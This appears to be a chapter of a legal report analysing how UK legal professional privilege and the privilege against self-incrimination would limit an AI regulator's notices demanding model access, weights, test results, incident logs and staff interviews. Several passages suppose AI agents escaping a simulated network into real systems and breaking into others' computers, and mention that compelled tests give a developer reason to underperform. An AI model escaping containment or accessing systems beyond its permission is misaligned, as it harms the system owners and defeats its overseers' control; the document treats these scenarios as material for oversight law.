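A developer would rely on ENRC to withhold its report on an AI incident. The regulator would probably answer with *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1980). After a railway worker died in a collision, his widow sued the Board and asked for its internal report on the accident. Although the report was marked for the Board's solicitor, the House of Lords ordered the Board to disclose it because litigation was not the report's dominant purpose. The Board had wanted it just as much to prevent further accidents.

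*Waugh* seems closer to an AI incident. A company accused of bribery may investigate mainly because it fears the authorities, whereas a developer whose agents have broken into other people's computers must find the cause before it can safely run them again. It may also owe its customers an explanation. If one report served all these purposes, litigation privilege would probably fail. The developer could try to commission an engineering report to fix the problem and a separate report for its defence lawyers. The regulator would then get the engineering report, which testers need most.

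Litigation privilege also depends on whether the regulator's work is adversarial. A routine safety evaluation is not, but it can lead to proceedings that are. In *Tesco v Office of Fair Trading* (2012), the Competition Appeal Tribunal found that a competition investigation was adversarial once the regulator had formally set out its accusations. If an AI regulator accused a developer of breaking the law, litigation privilege would probably apply to whatever the developer prepared in response.

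### Why a notice cannot reach privileged material

Under the principle of legality, general words in a statute do not remove privilege. The leading case concerned a tax avoidance scheme that the bank Morgan Grenfell had sold to Tesco. The bank openly explained how the scheme worked, but a tax inspector also wanted its lawyers' advice on whether the scheme would succeed. He sent the bank a notice under an Act that let him demand any relevant documents in its possession.

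In *R (Morgan Grenfell & Company Ltd) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax* (2002), the House of Lords held that the Act did not allow the tax inspector to demand the legal advice. The Inland Revenue had argued that because the Act expressly protected privileged papers in a lawyer's hands, Parliament must have left the client's copies unprotected. Taxation's *Client's privilege* (2002) reports that the Lords considered this distinction irrational, because the privilege belongs to the client wherever the papers are. The inspector also needed an independent tax commissioner's consent before sending the notice, but this did not help the Revenue. Similarly, a judge's approval of an AI access notice would not extend the notice to privileged documents.

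A new Act could override the privilege, but CMS's *House of Lords reject Inland Revenue's claim to legally privileged documents* reports Lord Hoffmann's view that the Act would have to be unambiguous and compatible with Convention rights. Judges do occasionally find that an Act has overridden privilege by implication. In *McE* (2009), the Lords held that an Act on covert surveillance allowed the police to bug a detained suspect's meetings with his solicitor, even though the Act did not mention privilege. An access notice is easier to reconcile with privilege because the recipient can remove protected papers before replying, whereas a suspect who does not know that the police are listening has no chance to withhold privileged material.

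Regulators have tried to avoid the rule. While investigating the audit of the retailer Sports Direct, the Financial Reporting Council, which supervises auditors, demanded documents from the company. Sports Direct withheld some as privileged. The regulator argued that it was investigating the auditor rather than Sports Direct, and that showing the documents to a regulator in confidence would be at most a technical infringement of privilege. The High Court accepted this argument.

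In *Sports Direct v Financial Reporting Council* (2020), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that a regulator may override legal professional privilege (LPP) when the breach is only technical. Legal Futures' *No special rules allowing regulators to override LPP* quotes Lady Justice Rose's conclusion that there could be "no override of even a technical breach of privilege". AISI could not obtain a developer's legal advice by promising to keep it secret and use it only for research.

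Sports Direct had also withheld existing documents because they were attached to privileged emails. The regulator won on this point because, as DLA Piper explain, attaching the documents did not make them privileged. The Financial Reporting Council (2020) therefore described the outcome as a partial success for Sports Direct. If a developer emailed its solicitor for advice and attached an existing spreadsheet of test scores, the email would be privileged but the spreadsheet would not.

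### Two ways to write the protection

The Financial Reporting Council's power came from regulations that protected anything a person could refuse to produce in High Court proceedings on the ground of legal professional privilege. Section 2 of the Criminal Justice Act 1987 limits the Serious Fraud Office's powers in similar terms. This wording has the advantage of covering both legal advice privilege and litigation privilege on any subject, and it reflects changes in the case law without amendment.

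Section 143 of the Data Protection Act 2018 is narrower. It protects communications between lawyer and client about rights and duties under data protection law, along with communications for proceedings under that law. If a developer asked its solicitor whether an incident had broken both data protection law and the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the section would cover the advice on data protection law but not, on its wording, the advice on the 1990 Act.

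A court would probably protect the whole answer anyway, as *Morgan Grenfell* suggests, but testers might wait months for a ruling. If Parliament copied section 143 into an AI Act, it would create the same uncertainty over advice on copyright, contracts or criminal liability. The High Court formula would avoid that uncertainty if it covered every kind of request.

### Communications that further wrongdoing

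Privilege does not cover communications that further a crime, fraud or similar dishonesty. This rule, the iniquity exception, applies even if the lawyer did not know what the client was planning.

In *Al Sadeq v Dechert* (2024), the Court of Appeal held that a person who relies on the exception to challenge privilege must normally show, on the material available at the time, that the wrongdoing more likely than not happened. If they do, communications that formed part of the wrongdoing or furthered it are not privileged. Karam Al Sadeq, a former official in the emirate of Ras Al Khaimah, claimed that lawyers from the firm Dechert had taken part in his unlawful detention and mistreatment while investigating an alleged fraud for the emirate. The lawyers denied it and withheld documents as privileged. The court found the evidence strong enough on some of his allegations, so the lawyers had to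 reconsider what they had withheld.

The best evidence of a developer's dishonesty may be in the privileged documents that a regulator cannot see. To obtain them, the regulator would probably need evidence from elsewhere, such as a whistle-blower's account or staff messages that contradicted the company's answers. Evidence of poor safety practice would not be enough. Privilege would cover a conversation in which executives asked a solicitor whether they had to report an incident, but not one in which they asked for help rewriting the logs before the regulator saw them. It would also cover a conversation a month later about how to defend a charge of falsifying the logs, unless that conversation was itself part of a cover-up.

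*Al Sadeq* also helps companies that hire law firms to run investigations. The court accepted that legal advice privilege could cover a firm's reports to its client on its findings if the client had hired the firm for its legal skills. Under *Three Rivers (No 5)*, however, the privilege still does not cover what ordinary employees tell the lawyers.

### Sifting disputed documents

When a company receives a notice, it decides for itself which documents are privileged and hands over the rest. It should explain what it has withheld and why, without revealing the legal advice. If the regulator disagrees, a court decides, and the judge can read the documents privately if the explanation is inadequate.

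When investigators take a whole laptop or copy a server, they collect privileged and ordinary documents together. Technical staff usually search for the names of lawyers and law firms and set aside anything that might be privileged. An independent barrister then reads those documents and gives investigators only the ones that are not privileged. In *R (McKenzie) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2016), the High Court allowed the SFO to use its own technical staff for the first step, but required a system that could reasonably be expected to keep potentially privileged documents from its investigators until an independent lawyer had reviewed them.

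The order of these steps matters because privilege mainly gives a right to refuse disclosure. In *McE*, Lord Phillips explained that privilege did not make material inadmissible if a prosecutor obtained it, even improperly. A court can order the return of a document disclosed by mistake, but it cannot undo what an investigator has learned from reading it.

An AI Act could set a deadline for listing disputed documents and provide for an independent barrister to review them and a quick route to a judge. Testing could continue in the meantime, since a dispute about a few emails is no reason to delay query access to the model.

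A developer can also choose to share privileged material. In 2011 the law firm Jones Day warned ENRC that voluntary disclosure to the SFO carried a significant risk of losing privilege. Companies reduce that risk by agreeing in writing that the recipient may use the documents only for a stated purpose. In 2015 the High Court held that RBS could still assert privilege against a customer over documents it had shown to regulators on confidential terms. AISI could use similar agreements to see legal analysis that no notice could compel a developer to disclose.

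### A narrower privilege in Brussels

An email between a company and its in-house lawyer can be privileged under English law but not in a European Commission competition investigation. In 2003 Commission officials, with help from the Office of Fair Trading, searched premises of the chemicals group Akzo Nobel in Manchester. They copied two emails between a manager and one of the group's in-house lawyers, who was a member of the Dutch bar. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that the emails were not privileged because an in-house lawyer, even one bound by a bar's ethical rules, was not independent enough of their employer.

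EU competition law also limits the privilege to lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area. It therefore would not cover an American developer's US lawyers, whether in-house or external. The Commission can also demand documents from AI developers under the EU's AI Act, but it is unclear whether judges would apply *Akzo* there. Parliament would have to legislate clearly to apply the Commission's narrower version of privilege to a British AI regulator's demands. The regulator would then gain access to much in-house legal advice, but developers might stop putting difficult questions to their in-house lawyers in writing.

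### Privilege and the sample notice

The developer could not rely on privilege to refuse query access under request 1 or the weights under request 2. Weights are the product of training, not a communication with a lawyer, and sending a copy to a solicitor would not make them privileged. If the unreleased model had access to the company's files, a tester's prompt might bring up legal advice, but the developer could prevent this by giving testers a version without that access.

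Request 3 is more difficult. Suppose the developer's solicitors hired an outside laboratory to test whether the model could help to make a weapon, so that they could advise on the company's legal duties. In a similar case, *Wheeler v Le Marchant* (1881), solicitors had exchanged letters with surveyors to advise their client. The Court of Appeal held that the letters were not privileged because no litigation was in prospect. The laboratory's results would likewise not be privileged, but the solicitors' memo explaining what the results meant for the company's legal position would be.

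If the developer had commissioned the tests to defend a claim it reasonably expected, litigation privilege would cover the results. Testers could still learn much of what the tests had shown, because they could run their own tests under request 1 or order a new one under request 7. They might lose time and miss results they had not thought to look for.

In request 4, the engineers' messages during the incident would not be privileged, because they were written to deal with the agents and nobody was asking for legal advice. The regulator could also demand an incident report that the developer had written mainly to fix its controls, but not one written mainly for its defence. This gives a developer an incentive to put its lawyers in charge of every investigation, so that it can claim the report was written for its defence. ENRC's lawyers had advised it on taking "all possible practical steps"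 to keep its documents privileged. Parliament could weaken this incentive by requiring developers to send the regulator a factual report on every serious incident within a fixed time. The developer could not withhold that report, because it would be written for the regulator.

Staff interviewed under request 5 could decline to reveal the company's legal advice, but they could not withhold what they had seen and done merely because they had already told the company's lawyers. The privilege in the company's advice belongs to the company, so an engineer could not waive it. An engineer who had hired a personal solicitor would hold a separate privilege in that solicitor's advice, which the company could not waive.

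The developer would be producing the results of the new test in request 7 for the regulator, so they would not be confidential from it. Legal advice on how to comply with the request would remain privileged.

### Customers' conversations and AI tools

The customer logs in request 6 could contain other people's privileged material. A solicitor might use the developer's model to summarise a client's witness statement, or a company might paste in its barrister's opinion. Any privilege belongs to the client, and the developer cannot waive it. *Sports Direct* confirms that a regulator's notice cannot override privilege.

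However, the customer may already have lost privilege. In *Munir v Home Secretary* (2026), the Upper Tribunal dealt with lawyers who had cited false authorities generated by AI. It also warned that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain and waives privilege, the Law Society Gazette reports. The tribunal said that lawyers can use closed tools for tasks such as summarising without these risks (quoted in Goodwin, 2026). According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, no English court or tribunal had directly addressed the issue before.

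"Open-source" is an odd description of ChatGPT, whose underlying models OpenAI does not generally publish. Slaughter and May think the tribunal was distinguishing tools that retain and train on what users type from tools that keep it confidential. On that reading, logs from a law firm's business account would often remain privileged, while logs from a free consumer account might not. Many accounts will fall between the two, such as those where the provider stores conversations for a few weeks but does not train on them.

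Later courts may not follow *Munir* even for consumer accounts. The case was about professional misconduct, and Osborne Clarke indicate that the tribunal was not asked to rule on privilege. Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, argues that what actually happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read the decision. A company's servers are not a public place, and English law often treats information as confidential after its owner has shared it with one recipient on restricted terms. If the logs were in the public domain, the regulator would not need a notice to get them. Official guidance for judges supports the tribunal's caution. According to Carter Camerons, the October 2025 guidance was to treat anything typed into a public chatbot as published to the world. However, this is practical advice and does not decide what is privileged.

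Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice is in a weaker position to claim privilege than a solicitor who uploads a document. *Prudential* limits legal advice privilege to advice from lawyers, so it would almost certainly not cover a chatbot's advice. A person preparing for a court case might still claim litigation privilege over the conversation, but no English court appears to have decided whether such a claim would succeed. According to Chambers, the American court in *Heppner* held that privilege had never arisen in a defendant's exchanges with an AI tool. The court left open whether the result would have been different if his lawyer had told him to use it.

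The developer could not read millions of conversations to find the privileged ones, but it could exclude the accounts of law firms and legal departments, search the remaining logs for signs of legal advice and send doubtful conversations to an independent barrister. These steps would still miss some privileged material, such as a small business owner's summary of what a solicitor had said on the phone. The risk of disclosing such material would be much smaller if the regulator asked only for conversations that the developer's systems had already flagged as possible misuse.

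## The privilege against self-incrimination

The privilege against self-incrimination is a person's right to refuse to supply evidence that would expose them to prosecution or a penalty. It would matter most for requests 4 and 5 of the sample notice, which seek the records of an AI break-in and an explanation from staff. Legal professional privilege would not stop the regulator from asking an engineer what happened, but the privilege against self-incrimination could let her refuse to answer. Because such refusals might leave investigators without the facts they need, Parliament often removes the privilege, and courts accept this more readily than the removal of privilege for legal advice.

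### Who can claim it

According to the New Law Journal, the privilege comes from the common law and was later codified in section 14 of the Civil Evidence Act 1968. In legal proceedings other than criminal ones, section 14 allows a person to refuse to answer a question or produce a document if doing so would "tend to expose" them to proceedings for an offence or a penalty. The right extends to answers that would expose a spouse or civil partner, but not a colleague or employer. The section's rules on statutory investigations apply only to earlier Acts, so a developer resisting a notice under a new AI Act would have to rely on the common law.

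The Court of Appeal said in *Triplex v Lancegaye* (1939) that companies can also claim the privilege, because they can be prosecuted just as people can. Courts in the United States and Australia do not give companies this right, so an American developer could have more protection in England than at home.

The danger of prosecution must be "real and appreciable", a test from *R v Boyes* (1861). A witness to election bribery had received a royal pardon but still refused to answer, because a pardon could not stop the House of Commons from impeaching him. The judges thought impeachment too unlikely to count. But once there is a real risk, courts give the witness some latitude, because proving the danger in full would mean revealing the answer. The privilege also covers answers that fall short of a confession but would help a prosecutor to build a case.

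The privilege covers only UK offences and penalties. In the 1970s, the mining company Rio Tinto Zinc withheld documents wanted for a US civil case about a cartel, because the European Commission might have fined it if they had become public. As the Privy Council's *Volaw Trust and Corporate Services Ltd v Comptroller of Taxes* (2019) explains, those fines counted because European competition law was then part of UK law. Since Brexit, a fine under the EU's AI Act would almost certainly be a foreign penalty, so a developer could not refuse to answer a British regulator for fear of one.

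The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Jersey and several other places, explained this limit in *Brannigan v Davison* (1997). If the privilege covered foreign crimes, other countries could decide what a domestic court could ask by choosing what to criminalise. A developer whose agents had broken into an Australian government portal therefore could not rely on the common law privilege merely because it feared prosecution in Australia.

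### How statutes remove it

The leading case on removal of the privilege began in 1995, when a council inspector found more than 100 tonnes of clinical waste in trailers and a warehouse near Hertford. Green Environmental Industries appeared to be using the sites without a licence. After clearing the waste, the council used a statutory power to ask the company who had supplied it, who had carried it, where else the company operated, and about three bins that had disappeared from one of the sites. The company asked the council to promise not to use its answers in a prosecution, and the council refused.

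In *R v Hertfordshire County Council, ex parte Green Environmental Industries Ltd* (2000), the House of Lords held that the company had to answer the council's questions. The Act that gave the council its power to ask did not mention self-incrimination, but the judges found that it had removed the privilege by implication. According to a case summary on InforMEA, a database of environmental law, they reasoned that the power existed to protect public health and the environment, that authorities often needed information urgently, and that the policy would fail if the people who knew most about a hazard could stay silent. At any trial, the judge could still exclude the answers, and any evidence found through them, if using them would be unfair.

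By the time the case reached the Lords, the company had conceded that the Act removed the privilege. The concession might have weakened the decision as a precedent, but Lord Hoffmann gave his own reasons for agreeing with it, and in 2019 the Privy Council saw no reason to question the decision. The Court of Appeal had already reached a similar result for company inspectors in *In Re London United Investments Plc*.

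Two years after *Green*, in *Morgan Grenfell*, the Lords refused to read general words as removing legal professional privilege. The difference makes sense because the authorities had more need of the information in *Green*. The council might never have found the missing bins without Green's answers, whereas the tax inspector could learn how Morgan Grenfell's scheme worked without reading its lawyers' opinion of it.

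An AI access Act that did not mention self-incrimination would probably remove the privilege by implication, as the waste legislation does. After an incident, the regulator might need to know within hours whether agents were still active on someone else's servers, and perhaps only the developer's engineers could tell it. The argument for removing the privilege is weaker for a routine evaluation before release, when nothing has gone wrong. A developer could ask the court to read the power as removing the privilege only in an emergency, but if the same clause covered both situations, the court might be reluctant to give it two meanings.

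Parliament can avoid that dispute by expressly removing the privilege in the Act. Under section 13 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, nobody may refuse to answer questions in property proceedings on the ground that the answer might incriminate them of fraud or a related offence, but the answer is inadmissible against them in a prosecution for those offences. Statutes that remove the privilege now usually include a similar restriction on how the answers can be used.

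### The partial privilege in data protection law

The Data Protection Act 2018 keeps part of the privilege. Under section 143(6), in *Part 6 Enforcement* (2018), an information notice does not require a person to provide information that would reveal evidence of an offence and so expose them to proceedings. The next subsection removes this protection for offences under the Act and for certain offences of making false statements. The protection is also narrower than the common law privilege because it covers offences but not civil penalties. A company therefore could not refuse to answer merely because the Information Commissioner might fine it.

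In October 2018 the Commissioner served such a notice on Doorstep Dispensaree, a pharmacy that supplied medicines to care homes. According to *Doorstep Dispensaree Ltd (appellant) v The Information Commissioner (respondent)* (2024), the medicines regulator had searched under a warrant that July and had told the Commissioner about how the pharmacy seemed to be handling personal data. The regulator was also running a criminal investigation, in which the pharmacy's superintendent had answered "no comment". The pharmacy argued that the Commissioner was using her powers to help that investigation, and that a notice demanding incriminating answers was void.

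In *Doorstep Dispensaree Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2019), the First-tier Tribunal dismissed the company's appeal against the Commissioner's notice. It reasoned that section 143(6) limits what the recipient must supply but does not stop the Commissioner from sending the notice. She would rarely know in advance which answers might be incriminating, so Parliament could hardly have meant the notice's validity to depend on that. The recipient can raise the risk of self-incrimination after receiving the notice, and the Commissioner must then consider the objection before deciding whether to cancel the notice or ask a court to enforce it.

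The pharmacy's position was weak partly because it said very little about the scope of the criminal investigation, and claimed to know little. A developer in the same position would need to name the offence it feared and explain, question by question, how an answer could help to prove it. The tribunal also suggested that notices should tell recipients about section 143, which this one did not. First-tier decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning would suit an AI statute with similar wording, because an AI regulator would know even less about what offences a developer's engineers might admit to.

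Copying section 143(6) into an AI Act without changes would be a mistake. The developer would have to answer questions about offences under the AI Act, but it could refuse to supply evidence of computer hacking, which is an offence under a different Act. The regulator would then lose information in the kind of incident that request 4 concerns. The subsection also applies to "information" in general, so a developer could argue that it covered existing staff messages as well as new answers, even though human rights law gives existing documents much less protection.

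### Funke and Saunders

If an Act removed the common law privilege, a developer would still have the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 does not mention self-incrimination, but the European Court of Human Rights treats the privilege as part of a fair trial.

In the early case of *Funke v France* (1993), French customs officers searched Mr Funke's house, found foreign bank statements and ordered him to produce more. He refused, so a French court fined him and added a daily penalty for delay. Although nobody prosecuted him for the suspected customs offences, the Strasbourg court found a breach because the authorities had tried to make him provide evidence of his own alleged crimes when they were "unable or unwilling" to get it elsewhere.

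The leading case is *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996). Ernest Saunders had been chief executive of the brewer Guinness during its takeover of the drinks company Distillers. Government inspectors compelled him to answer questions. He faced up to two years in prison if he refused, and prosecutors later read parts of the transcripts to the jury at his fraud trial. The European Court of Human Rights held that this use of his answers made the trial unfair, but it did not find fault with the questioning itself.

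The judges added that the privilege does not normally cover material with "an existence independent of the will of the suspect". Their examples were documents seized under a warrant; breath, blood and urine samples; and tissue for DNA tests. The usual explanation is that such material is more reliable than testimony, because a threat of prison may lead a witness to say something false but does not change what is already in a blood sample or an old email.

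*Saunders* is hard to reconcile with *Funke*, since the bank statements in *Funke* also existed independently of their owner's will. The Strasbourg court added to the difficulty in *JB v Switzerland* (2001), when it found a breach after tax officials had repeatedly fined a man for withholding documents about his investments. But in *Allen v United Kingdom* (2002), it rejected a complaint from a taxpayer who had to declare his assets or pay a penalty of up to £300. The court said that tax systems could hardly work without such declarations. Allen was convicted of lying in his declaration, not of refusing to make one.

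*Allen* and *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007) give regulators some support. In *O'Halloran*, the court allowed the police to ask a car's keeper who had been driving it, reasoning that people who choose to keep cars accept certain duties as part of the regulatory system. An AI regulator could make the same argument about companies that choose to build frontier models. But the police had asked one narrow question, and an order to explain a security failure would require far more information.

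### Images, encryption keys and company records

English judges generally preferred *Saunders* to *Funke*. In *C plc v P* (2007), a company suing for breach of copyright had obtained an order to search P's premises and computers. An expert examining the computers found indecent images of children. P claimed the privilege, but a majority of the Court of Appeal held that it did not cover the images, because they had existed before the search order and independently of it. Lawrence Collins LJ dissented. On the majority's approach, a developer could not withhold existing logs or messages just because they incriminated it.

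Encrypted files complicate this, because investigators may already have the data and need only the suspect's key. In *R v S and A* (2008), two men were charged with conspiring to help a third breach a control order, a set of restrictions on a terrorism suspect. The police ordered them to disclose the keys to encrypted files. The Court of Appeal held that a key exists independently of the suspect's will, like the contents of a locked drawer. But it accepted that knowing the key could itself be incriminating if the files contained evidence of a crime. The court still allowed the orders, since the trial judge could exclude evidence about where the key came from.

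A developer that supplied the key to its own incident logs would reveal little by doing so, because nobody doubts that the logs belong to the company. But an engineer who supplied the key to encrypted notes on a personal drive would show that she controlled the drive and probably knew what was on it.

*Volaw* concerned a trust company in Jersey that administered businesses connected with a Norwegian, Berge Larsen. Norway suspected tax offences and asked Jersey for help. Jersey's tax authority then served notices on Volaw demanding all its documents on the named companies. Volaw argued that it could not be compelled to hand over documents that might incriminate it. The authorities replied that the privilege never covers documents that already exist.

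The Privy Council thought the authorities had put their case "too categorically", because the European Court of Human Rights had sometimes applied the privilege to physical evidence. In *Jalloh v Germany* (2006), that evidence was a bag of cocaine that police had forced a suspected drug dealer to vomit up. Volaw still lost when the judges applied four factors from *Jalloh*: the severity of the compulsion, the weight of the public interest, the safeguards in place, and how the authorities would use the material. Volaw faced only a fine, tax evasion and fraud were serious, and a trial court could decide later whether to admit the documents.

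Privy Council decisions do not normally bind English courts, but the courts would give this one great weight because it came from seven senior judges. Under the decision, a developer that tries to stop a notice for documents before any trial will usually fail. It has a better chance if it objects later, when a prosecutor tries to use the documents obtained through the notice.

Punishing silence is an exception. The Privy Council accepted that prosecuting someone for refusing to incriminate themselves can breach Article 6 even if no other trial follows. It distinguished Volaw's case from *Funke* because nobody had yet prosecuted Volaw for refusing. A regulator that fined a developer for withholding documents while the police were investigating the same incident would therefore be in a less certain legal position than one that had only sent the notice.

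### De Legé and documents the authorities know about

In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights tried to explain its case law on compelled documents in De Legé v Netherlands. Belgian investigators had come across stolen records from a bank in Luxembourg, and Dutch tax officials used them to identify Levinus de Legé as a customer. A Dutch judge ordered him to hand over his bank statements or pay €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000. He complied. The statements showed lower figures than the officials had estimated, so they reduced his fine for undeclared assets.

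In *De Legé v. the Netherlands* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no breach. It said that in financial cases the privilege does not cover the use of documents if the authorities can show that they were seeking specific, relevant documents that they already knew existed. A demand for documents that officials merely think must exist is a "fishing expedition", which the court compared to forced testimony because in both cases the suspect tells the authorities about something they did not know. Escobar Veas (2023) likens this reasoning to the US "foregone conclusion" doctrine, under which handing over a document is not testimony if the government already knows that it exists and who has it.

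Ligthart (2022) doubts that the judgment in *De Legé v. the Netherlands* makes the law clearer. He points out that the privilege still applies when investigators get testimony by asking very precise questions about facts they already know. He also says that the court has never properly explained why material independent of a suspect's will should be exempt from the privilege. The exemption makes sense if the privilege is meant to prevent unreliable evidence, but it is harder to defend if the privilege is also meant to protect a suspect's freedom not to help the prosecution.

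Many scholars prefer what Ligthart calls a means-based approach, under which the privilege applies if the authorities need the suspect's active help. It would protect documents that only the suspect could fetch, but not those that police could find in a search. This would help an American developer, because British officers cannot search a data centre in Oregon, and a regulator might be unable to get the weights or logs there without the company's cooperation.

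*De Legé* makes that argument difficult. Luxembourg's bank secrecy laws prevented the Dutch authorities from lawfully obtaining the statements without De Legé's cooperation, but he still lost. UK courts must take the judgment into account but need not follow it, and they might hesitate to apply a test designed for financial cases to AI safety.

There is also some tension between *De Legé* and *Volaw*. The notices in *Volaw* demanded "all documents and records" about named companies, which is closer to the sweeping demand in *JB v Switzerland* than to the itemised order in *De Legé*. An AI regulator can reduce the risk by identifying documents as precisely as possible. It could ask for messages in a particular channel between two dates, or for the results of evaluations mentioned in the developer's published safety reports.

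### Whether companies have the same right

Courts have not settled how far the Article 6 privilege protects companies. In *Volaw* the authorities conceded that it applied to companies, so the judges did not have to decide. The question would matter a great deal if an AI Act removed the common law privilege, because Article 6 would then be a company's main protection against the use of its answers.

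EU law gives individuals a broader right to silence than companies. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case described in *De Legé*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could require a company to supply facts and existing documents, even if they helped to prove a breach, but could not make it admit the breach. In *Consob* (2021), the same court refused to apply its case law on companies to a person accused of insider dealing. It held that an individual's right to silence also covers factual answers that might support a prosecution or affect the penalty.

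There are good reasons for the distinction. A company does not suffer the distress of choosing between prison and confession, and it holds many of the records that investigators need. But a court can still convict a company on a false admission, and employees may lose their jobs because of the fine. A UK court would probably give companies some protection against the use of forced admissions at trial, and might well borrow the *Orkem* rule to do it.

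A company's directors cannot assume that a notice addressed to the company also compels them. In *Volaw* the company's officers argued that the notices did compel them, because they might be liable if they consented to, or connived at, an offence by the company. The Privy Council disagreed, since the notices were not addressed to the officers, the documents were not theirs, and other staff could produce them. The same reasoning would apply if the regulator sent written questions to the developer and let it choose who drafted the answers. An interview notice that named an engineer, however, would compel her personally.

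### Offences after an AI break-in

An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to prove a case against a human or the company. The obvious statute is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

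Suppose engineers told a group of agents to attack a simulated network, and the agents escaped into a real one. The engineers would not be guilty under section 1, however careless they had been, because they intended to access only the simulation, which they were entitled to attack, and did not know about any other access. If they found out and let the agents continue, a prosecutor could argue that they had the necessary knowledge. Their lawyers would reply that the section requires a person to cause a computer to act, and that failing to stop it is different. The prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the engineers had restarted the agents after finding out. The messages in request 4 would show who knew what, and when.

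The more serious offences also depend on knowledge. Under section 3, a person who does an unauthorised act intending to impair a computer, or reckless about whether it will, faces up to ten years in prison. Section 3ZA covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, for example to human welfare or national security, and can lead to life imprisonment. Recklessness about the damage is enough for section 3ZA too, but both offences require the defendant to have known that the act was unauthorised.

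Request 3 could also expose a developer to prosecution under section 3A, which makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for computer misuse. Test results showing that a model was good at hacking would not prove that belief, since security researchers want the same abilities. The results would be more damaging alongside messages in which managers discussed particular customers using the model to break into computers.

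Other offences require prosecutors to prove less. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the controlling organisation's consent, subject to certain defences. If agents copied patient records, a prosecutor might argue that engineers who had ignored repeated warnings were reckless. The only penalty is a fine. If the agents disrupted a hospital and put patients at risk, prosecutors might also consider section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect the public from the risks of their work so far as is reasonably practicable. They would not have to prove intent or knowledge, although applying that duty to escaped AI agents would be new.

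The main hacking offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 generally requires a significant link with the UK, such as a defendant or a target computer in the country. The Act can also apply to British nationals abroad if what they did was a crime there too. If a team in San Francisco launched agents that broke into a server in Virginia, they might have committed no UK offence, in which case the common law privilege would not apply.

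To convict a company of an offence that requires knowledge, prosecutors must attribute someone's state of mind to it. The traditional rule comes from *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), in which the House of Lords held that a shop manager's fault was not Tesco's, because he was not part of its "directing mind and will". At a large developer, this rule would usually exclude the knowledge of the engineers who ran the agents, and possibly that of their managers.

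The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the *Nattrass* rule for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes. A company is guilty if a senior manager commits one of them while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. "Senior manager" includes anyone who plays a significant role in decisions about how a substantial part of the business operates, so it could include the head of a research division. The 2023 list does not include computer misuse, but the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained a clause extending the senior manager rule to all offences. For conduct before that change takes effect, prosecutors would still have to satisfy the *Nattrass* rule to convict a developer of hacking.

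The wider rule still requires a senior manager to have committed the offence, including its mental element, so it would not turn an accident into a crime. But it would increase the number of people whose knowledge could lead to the company's conviction, making it easier for the company to show the "real and appreciable" danger that the common law privilege requires.

### Existing material and compelled answers

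The weights in request 2 existed before the notice, the regulator knows that they exist, and nobody created them to admit wrongdoing. The developer would almost certainly fail if it relied on Article 6 to withhold them. It would probably also fail with the customer logs in request 6, because its systems recorded them automatically. The customers could not rely on the privilege either, since nobody compelled them to type anything.

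The past results in request 3 and the incident records in request 4 also exist already, but the regulator may not know exactly what the developer has. A developer might object that a demand for "everything relevant to safety" was a fishing expedition. In that case, the regulator could first ask for a list of evaluations and incident documents, then request particular items. The list would itself be a compelled statement, but it would rarely reveal anything incriminating beyond the existence of the records.

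A duty to report serious incidents would help testers avoid disputes over legal professional privilege, but it would produce a different kind of document. The developer would write the report because the law required it, so the report would be a compelled statement, much like an answer in an interview. *Allen* suggests that Parliament can require such a report for regulatory purposes and penalise refusal. If prosecutors later used the report to prove that the company had committed an offence, the company would cite *Saunders*.

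Request 5 gives staff the strongest claim. An engineer who says what she knew about the controls is giving testimony, even if she states only technical facts. Under *De Legé*, Article 6 protects her if she already faces criminal proceedings or can expect them, or if a prosecutor later uses her compelled answers against her. In a routine interview with no criminal investigation expected, she would probably have to answer if the Act had removed the common law privilege. If the police had already arrested her, punishing her for silence could breach Article 6 by itself, as it did in *Heaney and McGuinness v Ireland* (2000), where the applicants had refused to answer questions after their arrest over a bombing.

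The developer's written answers might receive less protection. Under the *Orkem* approach, the regulator could ask which monitoring tools were running and when the first alert appeared. Asking "Why did you fail to contain the agents?" comes closer to demanding an admission. The regulator would lose little by asking about events in order and drawing its own conclusions.

### A test that nobody has run

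The new test in request 7 is the hardest case, because the evidence would not exist without the notice. *De Legé* defines pre-existing documents as those not created by the compulsion itself for the purpose of criminal proceedings. A developer would argue that the test evidence falls outside this definition, because the regulator is ordering it to make the evidence, does not know what the evidence will show, and needs the developer's staff to produce it. On the means-based approach, the privilege forbids this reliance on the suspect's help.

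The regulator would compare the test to a breath sample. A motorist has to blow into the machine, and no reading exists until he does, but *Saunders* treats breath as independent of his will. Likewise, the developer's staff start the test, but the model's behaviour determines the score. The regulator could also point to the words "for the purpose of the criminal proceedings", since its purpose in testing is to find out whether the model is safe. In *Qualcomm v Commission* (2021), another case summarised in *De Legé*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an order to produce a document that did not yet exist would not necessarily breach a company's rights. The company could refuse only if its answers might amount to an admission.

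The breath comparison works well only if the regulator controls the method. Results from an AI test depend heavily on the prompts, the tools the model can use and how hard staff try to bring out its abilities. If the developer chose all of these, its report would look more like a statement from an expert witness than a reading from a machine, and a developer that feared prosecution would have a reason not to try hard. If the regulator specified them and asked only for the raw outputs, the developer's choices would have much less effect on the result.

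A court would probably allow a compelled safety test whose design the regulator had fixed, at least while no prosecution was being considered. It would be less likely to allow the test if the notice also required the developer to explain a bad result, or to recreate an incident that the police were investigating. The regulator could avoid most of the problem by getting query access under request 1 and having AISI run the test. The developer would still have to provide the model, but its staff would not have to produce evidence against themselves or the company.

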